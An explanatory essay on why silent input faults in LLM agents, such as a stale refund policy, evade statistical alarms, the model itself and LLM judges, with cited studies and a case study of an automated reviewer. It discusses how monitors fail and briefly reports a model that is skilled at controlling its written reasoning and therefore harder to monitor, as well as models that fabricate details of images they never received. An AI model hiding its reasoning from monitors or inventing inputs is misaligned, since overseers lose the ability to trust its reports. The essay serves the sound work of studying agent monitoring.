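A shop with 1,000 refund requests a day would collect 100 in less than two and a half hours, but 40,000 would take 40 days. By then the agent would have handled 2,000 requests without the passage. The alarm also wouldn't identify those 2,000, because it shows only that the average has fallen.

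### A stale passage of the same length

More traffic helps only if the signals differ at least a little. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that as two batches of independent samples grow, the TV between them approaches 1 if the underlying distributions differ at all and stays at 0 if they are identical.

A stale passage can leave the distribution of the common signals unchanged. This happens if the 30-day and 14-day policies have the same number of tokens, and the agent's answers take the same time and have the same length and format under both. An alarm built on these signals with a 1% false-alarm rate would then detect 1% of the faulty requests, or 1% of the faulty batches if it tests batches, even after a billion requests.

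The refund agent may not meet this condition exactly. Under the 14-day rule it would refuse more requests, and if its refusals are longer than its approvals, its output token counts would rise slightly. In theory, an operator who knew both distributions could detect the stale policy by noticing that the counts had not risen.

In practice, the shop has no logs of the agent working under the new rule. Its baseline comes from October, when the agent read the same 30-day passage and was right to apply it. If customers keep making the same kinds of requests, the November logs look like October's. An alarm for changes in the agent's behaviour has nothing to detect, because only the shop's rule changed.

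### Drift in real traffic

The figure of 40,000 requests assumes that only the fault changes the average, but real traffic varies for other reasons too. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform. Inputs averaged about 5,850 tokens, ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000, and tended to get longer over the year. *ServeGen* (2025) reports that one model's average input grew by 13% between midnight and the afternoon. For the refund agent, a 13% rise would be 1,040 tokens, about 35 times the 30-token fall that the alarm has to detect.

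An operator can allow for daily patterns by comparing the same hour on different days. But with 40,000 requests, the alarm fires when the average falls only about 17 tokens below normal, so a small harmless change could set it off. These studies cover many customers and tasks, so an agent with one narrow job should vary less.

Requests may not be independent either. During a sale, for example, many customers may write similar messages. If each pair of requests had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average would be at least 150 tokens however many requests the operator collected, and the detection rate for the 30-token fall would stay at about 1.7%.

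A real change in the signals may also have a harmless cause. Deleting 600 tokens of repetition from the policy lowers the token count as much as losing a passage of the same length. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied this problem in programs that AI agents had written to perform tasks without calling a model at each step. They changed the programs' environment and tried to detect the resulting failures with a monitor that had learned the normal range of many recorded measures. In Seaquest, an arcade game, the monitor missed only 5% of the failures, but it also raised alarms in 69% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked.

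### Combining signals and recording new ones

Most real faults probably change at least one signal a little. In 660 simulated customer-service runs, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found that the number of steps ranked a failed run above a successful one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Transcript length did so 64% of the time. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the shop tasks. In most of the failed runs, the agent had given up too early, so the results don't show how much input faults change the same signals.

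Adding more weak signals improves detection slowly. Four independent signals that each shift by 0.4 standard deviations are equivalent to one signal that shifts by 0.8. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection rises from 2.7% with one of these signals to about 6% with all four. The common signals, however, are not fully independent. Nixon and colleagues found that the delay before a model's first output token grows with the length of the input, so latency partly duplicates the token count.

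Recording something new can help far more, because it changes P₀ and P₁. Suppose most of the variation in the refund agent's token counts comes from the length of customers' messages. If the shop logs that length and subtracts it from the count, the standard deviation might fall from 1,500 to 300. Losing the passage would then shift the adjusted count by two standard deviations, and an alarm that checks each request separately would catch 37% of those affected.

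Cao and colleagues showed that a check can miss a failure if the event it tests never happens. In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that the number on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached any, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm, even though rescues fell to zero.

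Across the tested Seaquest programs, the agents' own checks missed 52% of failures. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics from the programs' records cut this to 4%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The failures had left traces in the records that the original checks didn't measure.

In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, the monitor that worked well in Seaquest missed 61% of failures. The changes affected formats, identities and nested data, which the monitor didn't record. The researchers later told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that only a failed check would bring it back to make repairs. Codex then wrote checks that compared the results of separate calls to the applications, and these missed none of the 122 failures in that test.

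New measures help only if they detect the particular fault. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) includes nine measures of content, such as how much a result differs from the query and whether it contains unusual characters. It had a 100% detection rate on deliberately corrupted contexts. But the old refund policy would probably look normal on these measures, because it matches the customer's question and contains ordinary text.

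### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It defines a gray failure as a case in which at least one application using a system detects that the system is unhealthy, while the system's own observer finds it healthy. The paper calls this difference in what the two can detect "differential observability".

For example, a server may regularly send a signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. If the part that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the failure detector reports that the server is healthy even though users get no answers.

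Huang and colleagues describe a similar incident with virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. A machine could lose its outside network connection while its heartbeats kept reaching the failure detector through a local route. Nothing repaired the machine until a customer reported the problem. Counters inside the machine had shown network traffic falling soon after the fault began, but the detector didn't read them. In the terms used above, TV was close to 0 for the heartbeats and much larger for the network counters.

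The refund error differs from a gray failure because the customer sees no sign of a failure. A customer whose machine loses its connection will notice and complain, but one who receives an undeserved refund sees a polite, normal answer and has no reason to report it. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases in which a system turns an internal error into a convincing false answer. Until the accountant questions the payment, neither the user nor the monitoring system observes a failure, so the case doesn't yet meet Huang and colleagues' definition of a gray failure.

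Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several aspects of a system's health instead of relying on one signal. They also suggest measuring what applications experience, for instance by sending test traffic between servers. Each morning, the shop could similarly send the agent a test request about a 20-day-old purchase. From 1 November, an approval would reveal the error if whoever maintained the test had changed the expected answer to a refusal.

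## Does the model notice that its inputs are missing or stale?

The model is the only part of an agent that reads the inputs themselves, so its objections could alert the operator to a problem. For example, the refund agent might reply that its policy looks out of date or that the list of past refunds seems incomplete. How often models object depends on the fault. They sometimes notice that a question lacks a necessary fact, but they often accept a clear answer from a document even when they would have given a better one without it.

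### Outdated documents and correct knowledge

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. In one medical case, doctors had routinely prescribed beta-blockers after heart attacks that left the heart pumping normally, and later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

The researchers first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with an outdated document in the context and checked whether it still gave the current answer. The test therefore counts only cases where the model had the information needed to contradict the document.

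In the neutral version, the context gave the old recommendation and its year, with no instruction about how to use it. This overturned 30% of 53 correct answers to medical questions from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of 51 from Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge raised the shares to 66% and 75%. With each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

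The higher figures partly measure obedience, since a model may recognise that advice is old and still follow it as instructed. Operators have good reason to give that instruction. For example, a shop wants its agent to apply the shop's refund policy rather than what the model learned about refunds in training.

The next table shows how many correct answers in each field the models changed after seeing an outdated document. The four open models were told to follow the document, and GPT-5.5 probably was too.

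| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 | 12 of 60 | 11 of 38 | 20 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 | 26 of 75 | 7 of 42 | 21 of 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 | 34 of 55 | 17 of 48 | 20 of 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 | 33 of 54 | 12 of 48 | 16 of 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 | 12 of 46 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 15 |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant to outdated documents. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field, but an outdated document overturned 89% of its correct medical answers. It did much better in the other fields, although those samples are small.

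Models also followed current documents. With a current document, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, including nearly all those they had got wrong without one. The refund agent resembles a model answering one of the questions it had got wrong. It learned nothing about this shop's refund period in training, so it has no knowledge that contradicts the old policy and would probably follow it as readily as the new one.

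### Dates and end dates

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. They took 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old guidance ended, and gave each model the same old document, the same question and two possible answers. They changed only the stated date of the question, from a time when the guidance applied to one when it no longer did. Two further versions also stated when the guidance ended, either in a sentence or in a small table.

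The figures below show how many percentage points the share of old answers fell once the guidance had expired. A model that always chose correctly would score 100.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

The large models could apply an end date almost perfectly, but they rarely worked out from the dates alone that the guidance had lapsed. Often nobody could work this out without knowing or reading that the guidance had been reversed.

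The researchers also examined the internal states of the two large models, using up to 20 questions where the answer changed with the date. When they copied the internal state at the question's date from one prompt into the other, the model's preferred answer changed too. Copying the state at the document's date had almost no effect.

If the refund policy in the index had included the line "valid until 31 October", a large model that was also given the current date would probably have refused the refund. But whoever wrote the 30-day policy didn't know when it would end, so someone would have had to add the line later. Whether that happens depends on how the shop stores validity periods.

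### Recognising a document as outdated

In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models directly whether each medical document was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen labelled one outdated document as superseded and 76 as uncertain, and labelled all but one of the current documents as current.

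If an operator treated every label except "current" as an alarm, Qwen would have a detection rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, far better than anything in its ordinary answers. However, the prompt included the document's date, and the outdated document in each pair was the older one, so Qwen may have based its labels on age. In that case, it would also flag old documents that are still valid.

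The labels had little effect on the models' answers. When told to follow the document, Llama gave a wrong or unclear answer on 35 of the 53 questions whose document it had labelled superseded. Qwen did so on 36 of the 49 questions where it had been uncertain. An operator who wants to know whether a model would flag a document as doubtful therefore has to ask it separately.

### Ranking newer documents first

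Because models tend to follow whatever they receive, Ahmed and colleagues tried to keep old documents out of the context. They built sets of one current and two outdated documents and ranked them by a score that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, plus a small bonus for wording that indicated a replacement.

With accurate dates, this method reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the outdated documents still overturned more than half of the correct answers in each case. Without dates, the benefit was at most 4 points, and one result got slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the method never selected the current document. It could not have helped the refund agent, because the shop's index held only the old policy.

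The study used only short documents that the researchers wrote from official sources in a fixed format, whereas real policies contain exceptions, headings and other clues. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025. In the end-date experiment, models chose between two answers, which may have made the task easier. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark, evolveQA, in which models that had chosen the current answer from a list often gave an outdated one when they answered in their own words.

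### When the context contains the correction

An agent is more likely to notice a stale input if something else in its context contradicts it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later information undermines something an assistant has stored about its user. It tests whether models can tell that the stored belief is outdated, reject a question that assumes it, and act on the new situation without a reminder.

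Models often accepted the outdated assumption in the question. They also struggled when a change in one part of the user's life affected another. For example, a user who mentions moving abroad has probably stopped going to the gym recorded in the assistant's notes. A careful person could work this out from the same text, so these are bad inferences. *Time Present and Time Past* also mentions a 2025 test in which all 15 models struggled to notice that a context came from the wrong period.

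### Questions with a fact missing

Noticing that a fact is missing and declining to answer are separate steps. Gu and colleagues measured both on the incomplete questions described earlier, which cover mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis. A second model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the gap and whether the final answer declined to give a solution.

The two unmodified models noticed the missing fact in about half the cases but declined to answer in only about a fifth. They often noticed it, then assumed a value and continued. The table compares them with three attempts to improve this. Each cell gives a percentage of the incomplete questions.

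| Version | R1-Distill-14B: noticed | R1-Distill-14B: declined | Qwen3-30B: noticed | Qwen3-30B: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.3 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 21.1 |
| Told to check for missing information | 56.5 | 52.7 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| Trained with rewards for declining correctly | 64.7 | 52.7 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Trained to judge first, then solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The last method makes the model write a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable", before it starts on a solution, and stop if the verdict is "unanswerable". This almost eliminated the cases where a model noticed a gap and answered anyway. But Qwen3 noticed gaps hardly more often than it did with a simple instruction, and it still didn't mention more than a quarter of them.

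The training also made the models decline more of the complete questions. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are incomplete. The trained R1-Distill model would decline 177 of them, along with about 745 complete requests. With the instruction alone, it would decline 105 incomplete requests and 39 complete ones. If declines were used as an alarm, the instruction alone would miss nearly half of the incomplete requests, but about three in four alarms would be correct.

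### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested identified missing information within roughly the first quarter of their written reasoning, then spent the rest trying to solve the problem anyway. In four of six model families, the version without reasoning training was better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, which suggests that reasoning training weakened the ability to decline them.

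The researchers therefore trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with this reward:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified refusal and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 3 of 10 and then correctly declines gets 0.65. If it stops reasoning at sentence 3 and declines, it gets 1.

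This training improved performance on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a reward that only penalised length. A reward for correctness alone also improved abstention and reduced accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points, so the extra term probably does more to save tokens than to catch missing inputs.

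For comparison, 83 people answered a sample of the questions. They recognised unanswerable ones well above chance and better than any of the reasoning models, even though the models' starting prompt included a warning that information might be missing. An ordinary agent's instructions may not include that warning.

### Missing images and empty results

Models can fail to notice that an input is missing entirely. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine, without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, without mentioning that the image was missing. A claims agent could likewise describe the damage to a product when the customer's photograph of it had failed to upload.

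Models are more cautious when a tool returns an empty result. When searches by Li and colleagues wrongly returned nobody, most answers expressed some doubt. Of 94 agent runs that ended with an empty result, 41% still led to a false statement that there were no matches, and 28% of the 94 led to one without any caveat. In 12%, the model invented a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies".

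Only 11 of the 94 runs tried a different search value before answering, and none of those recovered the missing results. An operator could still treat a sudden rise in cautious answers as an alarm, but agents would also answer cautiously when a search correctly found nothing.

### Passages that appear sufficient

A stale document usually answers the question, which makes it harder to doubt than an empty result. Setiawan (2026) compared the two cases using the same questions in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. In the "missing" condition, none of the five retrieved passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the correct name or number in one passage with a plausible wrong one. In a passage about the singer Tami Lynn, for example, the wrong name was Anne Archer.

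Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from two standard collections. When the prompt told them to decline if the context didn't contain enough information, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with a misleading passage. Of those wrong answers, 63% repeated the name or number planted in the passage.

Setiawan tried five approaches in total:

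| Approach | Answered despite misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Decline if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Decline if the answer differs from the model's own knowledge | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the model's own knowledge | 14.0% | 54.7% |

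Asking the model to reason first made little difference, because the passage did contain enough information. The last two approaches also had the model answer each question without any passages and used that answer for comparison. They caught more of the misleading passages but refused many questions the model could have answered correctly.

Even this comparison would fail for the refund agent, because no model can give a small shop's refund period from memory. When the model has no confident answer of its own, both checks accept the answer based on the passages. In one of Setiawan's tests, a model declined to answer 95% of the questions when given no passages, so the comparison added almost nothing.

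The models were small and compressed to run on an ordinary graphics card, and larger ones may be less likely to accept the edited passages. About 13% of a sample of these passages contained mismatched wording, which could have made the edits easier to spot. Outdated policies contain no such slips because they are genuine documents.

### Does stated confidence reveal the fault?

An operator might ask the model to rate its confidence, then investigate low scores. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models and nine sets of questions, some of which had no answer. A method was scored as correct if it declined a question the model would have got wrong or answered one the model would have got right, so tossing a coin would score 50%.

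Depending on the model, confidence stated in words scored between 49% and 59%, and confidence calculated from output token probabilities scored between 48% and 61%. Both are weak signals of errors in general, and input faults may be harder to detect than the average error. Setiawan found that misleading passages also made the models confident in their wrong answers. The refund agent would probably report high confidence too.

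### Does the written reasoning reveal it?

Written reasoning is more useful when the gap is visible. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, an operator would have found more than twice as many incomplete questions by searching the unmodified models' reasoning for mentions of missing information as by reading their final answers. The operator would also need to know how often the models express the same doubt about complete requests.

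Gourabathina and colleagues instead had a model reconstruct the question from the reasoning alone, then compared the result with the original. If the two differed, the model that wrote the reasoning had probably answered a different question, perhaps by inventing a detail the user never gave. This method scored between 70% and 76% and beat all five alternatives in 33 of 36 comparisons.

A check that has a model reconstruct the customer's question from the agent's reasoning would probably miss the refund error. The reasoning would apply the 30-day policy correctly, so the model could reconstruct the question exactly. The reasoning would help an engineer who already knows about the 14-day rule, because it names the rule that the agent applied.

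*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that models often corrected a tool's output without an obvious sign when they could recompute it, and trusted it almost completely when they couldn't. A good answer can therefore hide a broken tool. Models can't recompute data such as order records and policy dates, so they will rarely object when those are wrong.

Reasoning may also become less reliable as evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

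### The newest models

Models show signs of getting better at noticing visibly missing inputs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", the failure seen in the missing-image test. On factual questions without any documents, however, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

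OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at deciding when to fill a gap from context and when to ask. It says the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. If that holds for refunds, the model should ask for a missing purchase date instead of guessing it, and the operator could count those questions. Both accounts come from the developers and concern gaps that a model can detect. The most recent measured result on outdated documents is from June 2026, for GPT-5.5.

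Even a more capable model can't notice a fault in its inputs if nothing in its context indicates one. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that a stronger model may stop misreading a tool's output, but it can't tell whether that output is complete if the tool leaves that information out. Retrieval has the same problem because it rarely reports how much relevant material it failed to find.

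The limit on alarms also applies to the model. Apart from the date, the refund agent could receive the same text on 31 October, when the policy was correct, and on 5 November, when it was out of date. The policy's wording would therefore give the agent no more reason for suspicion on the second day than on the first. To detect the outdated policy, the agent would need information from outside that text, such as the live policy page.

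## Can a second model that reviews the work find these errors?

A reviewer could discover that the refund agent's rule is out of date by checking the shop's live policy page, even if the agent didn't. Many operators already use a second language model, called a judge, to score an agent's answers or read its whole trace. Whether a judge can find an input fault depends largely on what information it can access.

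An answer-only judge receives the customer's question and the agent's reply, so it can only assess whether the reply is plausible. In the refund case, the agent replies that a 20-day-old purchase is within the 30-day return period. The arithmetic is right and 30 days is a common limit, so the judge has no basis for flagging an error.

A same-context judge also receives the text that the agent read. It can catch an agent that misreads the policy or invents a purchase date, and it might notice an error message in place of the order history. But it also receives the 30-day passage, which supports the approval, so it has the same weakness as a grounding check.

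An independent judge can fetch the current policy and order records. It would find the 14-day rule and detect that the approval breaks it. In the variant where the shop pays twice, it would find the earlier refund if it requested every page of results. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for this design more generally, because a judge confined to the supplied text can't observe database records, files or live web content outside it. But the judge's access has to be independent of the agent's. If it searches the shop's old index, it will find the same 30-day passage.

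### How much the source text helps

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared judges with and without access to the text that an answer was based on. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its sources didn't include this information. An answer-only judge found no error in three attempts. When the same judge also received the sources, it found that one of them gave a price range.

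On LLM-AggreFact, the collection used to test grounding checkers, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for a missing source. These results show that a same-context judge has an advantage over an answer-only one, but not whether either would detect an outdated source.

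A judge that lacks information it needs can also make answers worse. In an instruction-following test, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the instructions. The share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. Operators should therefore be careful about letting an agent act on a judge's feedback automatically.

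### Can judges recognise a replaced document?

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) ran the closest test to the refund case in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They used internet technical standards called RFCs, whose publisher records which documents replace others. For 48 replacements, they wrote answers that cited the old document after it had been replaced, and asked LLM judges to check them. A judge got credit only if it objected on the grounds that the document had been replaced.

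A pilot with 24 of these replacements varied what Claude Opus 4.5 could see. The model's score was the percentage of outdated citations it caught minus the percentage of citations it wrongly flagged when the question was about a date before the replacement.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 |
| The cited document's title, date and abstract | 25 |
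| The same details for both the old and the new document | 71 |
| Both documents' details and a correct record of replacements | 100 |

The new document made a large difference, while the cited one added almost nothing. Even the lowest score may be too high for the refund case, because a model can learn published internet standards in training but not a small shop's return policy.

In the main experiment, four judges given a correct record of which documents had been replaced each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the same record, without a language model, would have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges could still read the details of each old document and its replacement. The table shows how many of those 24 they caught.

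| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record says "in force", with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With an incomplete record, the judges did worse than with none and usually passed the outdated citations without comment. Adding a warning largely fixed this for three of them but brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced, compared with none when it had the record without the warning. If the shop's judge relied on a list of policy changes that nobody had updated on 1 November, it might well approve the refund even when given both policies.

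The judges also seem to have relied on how similar the documents looked. They caught 29 to 33 of 33 replacements without a record when the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, but 2 to 13 of 15 when the titles differed. A shop that replaced its "Refund policy" with a page called "Returns and exchanges" might get worse results than the overall figures suggest.

### Finding the faulty step in a trace

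A judge that reads a whole trace has a harder task, because it must find the step where the run went wrong. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues tested this in *TRAIL* (2025), using 148 traces with 841 errors marked by human annotators. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the type and location of an error only 11% of the time.

Newer models and benchmarks haven't solved the problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced Traverse, a benchmark of runs that often have dozens of steps. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced TELBench, built from 1,000 traces of agents that search for and combine information. Whether each benchmark includes input faults depends largely on how it defines an error.

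| Benchmark | What counts as an error | Best result from a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | A mistake that annotators could identify from the trace | Type and location correct for 11% |
| Traverse | A wrong decision by the agent, given what it knew at the time | First mistake found in 27% of failed coding runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs |
| TELBench | A harmful claim or decision that evidence in the trace shows to be unsupported or wrong | First error found in 16% of traces with simple prompting |

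None of the errors in Traverse are input faults, because its annotators judged the agent's thoughts and actions but not what its tools returned. They would have marked the refund approval as correct. TELBench excludes any stale document that nothing else in the trace contradicts. TRAIL's annotators didn't check facts outside the trace either, so they couldn't have recognised such a document.

TRAIL includes some errors that can leave an input missing, such as failed tool calls and agents losing track of their context. It doesn't classify errors by whether the inputs were sound, so its published categories aren't enough to calculate the exact share of errors with unsound inputs. That share is probably small, because 42% of the errors involve formatting or ignored instructions, and system failures are rare. Nearly all the models scored zero at identifying context-handling errors, the category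 closest to truncated inputs.

Specialised methods do better, at least on the kinds of errors they were designed to find. Wang and colleagues built a system that lists an agent's claims, looks for support for each one in the trace, and checks whether later steps depend on unsupported claims. It found the first error in 20% to 24% of traces, compared with 10% to 16% for the same models with simple prompting. But it would treat the claim that the shop allows refunds for 30 days as directly supported, because the retrieved passage states it.

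Other methods have improved accuracy further but don't always transfer to new systems. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model that found the exact faulty step in 82% of traces from unfamiliar tasks. On traces from unfamiliar agent software, it found that step in 49%, no better than always choosing the last step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 50% average accuracy, counting guesses up to three steps early as correct. Repeated attempts alone weren't enough. Asking the same model directly 40 times and taking the most common answer gave about 30% accuracy on the stricter test of finding the exact step.

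A reviewing model also needs to see the content of the steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that GPT-4o never found the exact faulty step in the TRAIL traces when it received only each step's name, status and attributes.

Even a reviewing model with a perfect score on such a benchmark might not lead an operator to the input fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failed step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails, and attributes the failure to the agent that acted at that step. The refund agent arguably could not have succeeded from the start, because the index held only the old rule. The failure would then be attributed to the agent's first action, which would not show the shop that it needed to rebuild the index.

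Researchers could test judges on input faults by planting the faults in agent runs. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 runs with deliberately injected errors, labelled by responsible agent, step and type of failure. A similar collection with expired policies and missing pages would cover the input faults that current benchmarks leave out.

### An automated reviewer in daily use

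The only detailed account here of a reviewer running continuously is about the personal assistant that produced the false "platform crisis" report. People had found most of the assistant's silent failures by reading its output, so Wu tried to automate part of that reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes the resulting "observer", which checks that output daily for plausible but false content.

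The observer first applies five fixed rules that check for signs of past failures, such as error codes in text meant for the user, or blog posts presented as proven research. If a rule matches, a language model examines the output and must quote evidence from it word for word. Software discards any quotation that isn't in the output, and passes the output if no quotations remain. Since the observer mainly reads finished output, it resembles an answer-only judge.

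Wu first tested the rules without the language model. They caught all six examples of known failures and flagged none of four sound outputs, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of false output, including an invented conference acceptance. The samples are very small. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all sound outputs would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of four.

Wu pre-registered the live trial, fixing the rules for judging the results before looking at the data. The observer could begin to affect quality scores and send alerts only if it had no unfixed recurring false alarms, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and had either caught a real failure or raised no alarms throughout a trial period. On its first run, before that period began, it wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as filler text. Wu corrected the rule that caused the error, and the observer then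 raised no alarms for 26 days.

It went live in late July 2026 and raised no alarms on any of the 12 days with usable data. Wu therefore reports its live precision, the share of alarms that are real, as undefined under the pre-registered rules. The language model runs only when a rule fires, so it never ran in those 12 days, and the trial did not measure how well it works. By 5 October, another 56 daily runs had also produced no alarms.

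The assistant did fail during that time. In August its operator noticed that a nightly report had invented a label for the credibility of a source. The operator also found that nearly all the citations in these reports came from a single month, because the software sampled only one end of an archive. The same software dropped four sources before they reached the model, while the report's footer counted them among 19 sources analysed. In the last two cases the model received truncated input, and the observer had flagged neither. Wu then added rules for the invented labels and the single-month pattern.

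### The observer's own silent failures

The observer had ten silent failures of its own during development and the trial.

| What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| It looked for the list of jobs in the wrong places and checked only three disabled jobs for five days. | Its own report mentioned an old warning, which the operator investigated. |
| It read the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported that the document was cut off. | Someone checked the document. |
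| Preview runs saved their results in the live record. | An audit |
| Its tests added false failures to the live score history for about two months. | Wu collected the data to decide whether to let the observer go live. |
| Its launcher never loaded the setting that would make it go live. | Wu checked the switch before using it. |
| On the day it went live, its findings didn't affect the scores, although the report said they did. | An audit |
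| When the language model was 90% confident that an alarm was false, the record showed 90% confidence in the alarm. | The same audit |
| If it failed to save its daily report, it recorded a success. | A related audit |
| It twice reported that a working list for removing duplicates had failed. | The operator questioned its reports. |
| It didn't recognise some of the failure codes that jobs used, so it could have recorded a day of failures as normal. | A later code audit |

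Several of these failures came from faults in the reviewer's own inputs. It lacked the active jobs in the first case and had a truncated document in the second. In a similar eleventh failure, found after the trial, the reviewer read only the last result when a source ran several times a day. An operator who adds a reviewer therefore has to check its inputs too.

### How many alarms would be real?

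Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are faulty, and a judge detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the sound ones. It raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Even if the judge caught every faulty request, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 17%. For half the alarms to be real at a 90% detection rate, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

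Current judges can do much worse than this example. On the coding runs in Traverse, about half of which had failed, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32%. Based on the precision that Rahman and colleagues report, GPT-5.5 also flagged about 55% of the sound runs and Claude Opus 4.6 about 17%. The table applies those rates to a case where only 1% of runs are faulty.

| Judge | Real alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
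|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 90% detection | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | about 5,400 | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | about 1,700 | 1.8% |

These rates come from long and difficult coding tasks, so a judge that checks short refund decisions may do better. But when the refund policy is stale, nothing in the input to an answer-only or same-context judge reveals the fault, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

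### Why a weak reviewer can still be useful

A judge can read every request, which staff usually can't, and it can help them decide which ones to read. If staff have time to check 100 of the 10,000 requests in the example, a random sample will contain one faulty request on average, while a sample drawn from the judge's alarms will contain about 15. Staff should still read some requests that the judge passed, to learn which faults it misses.

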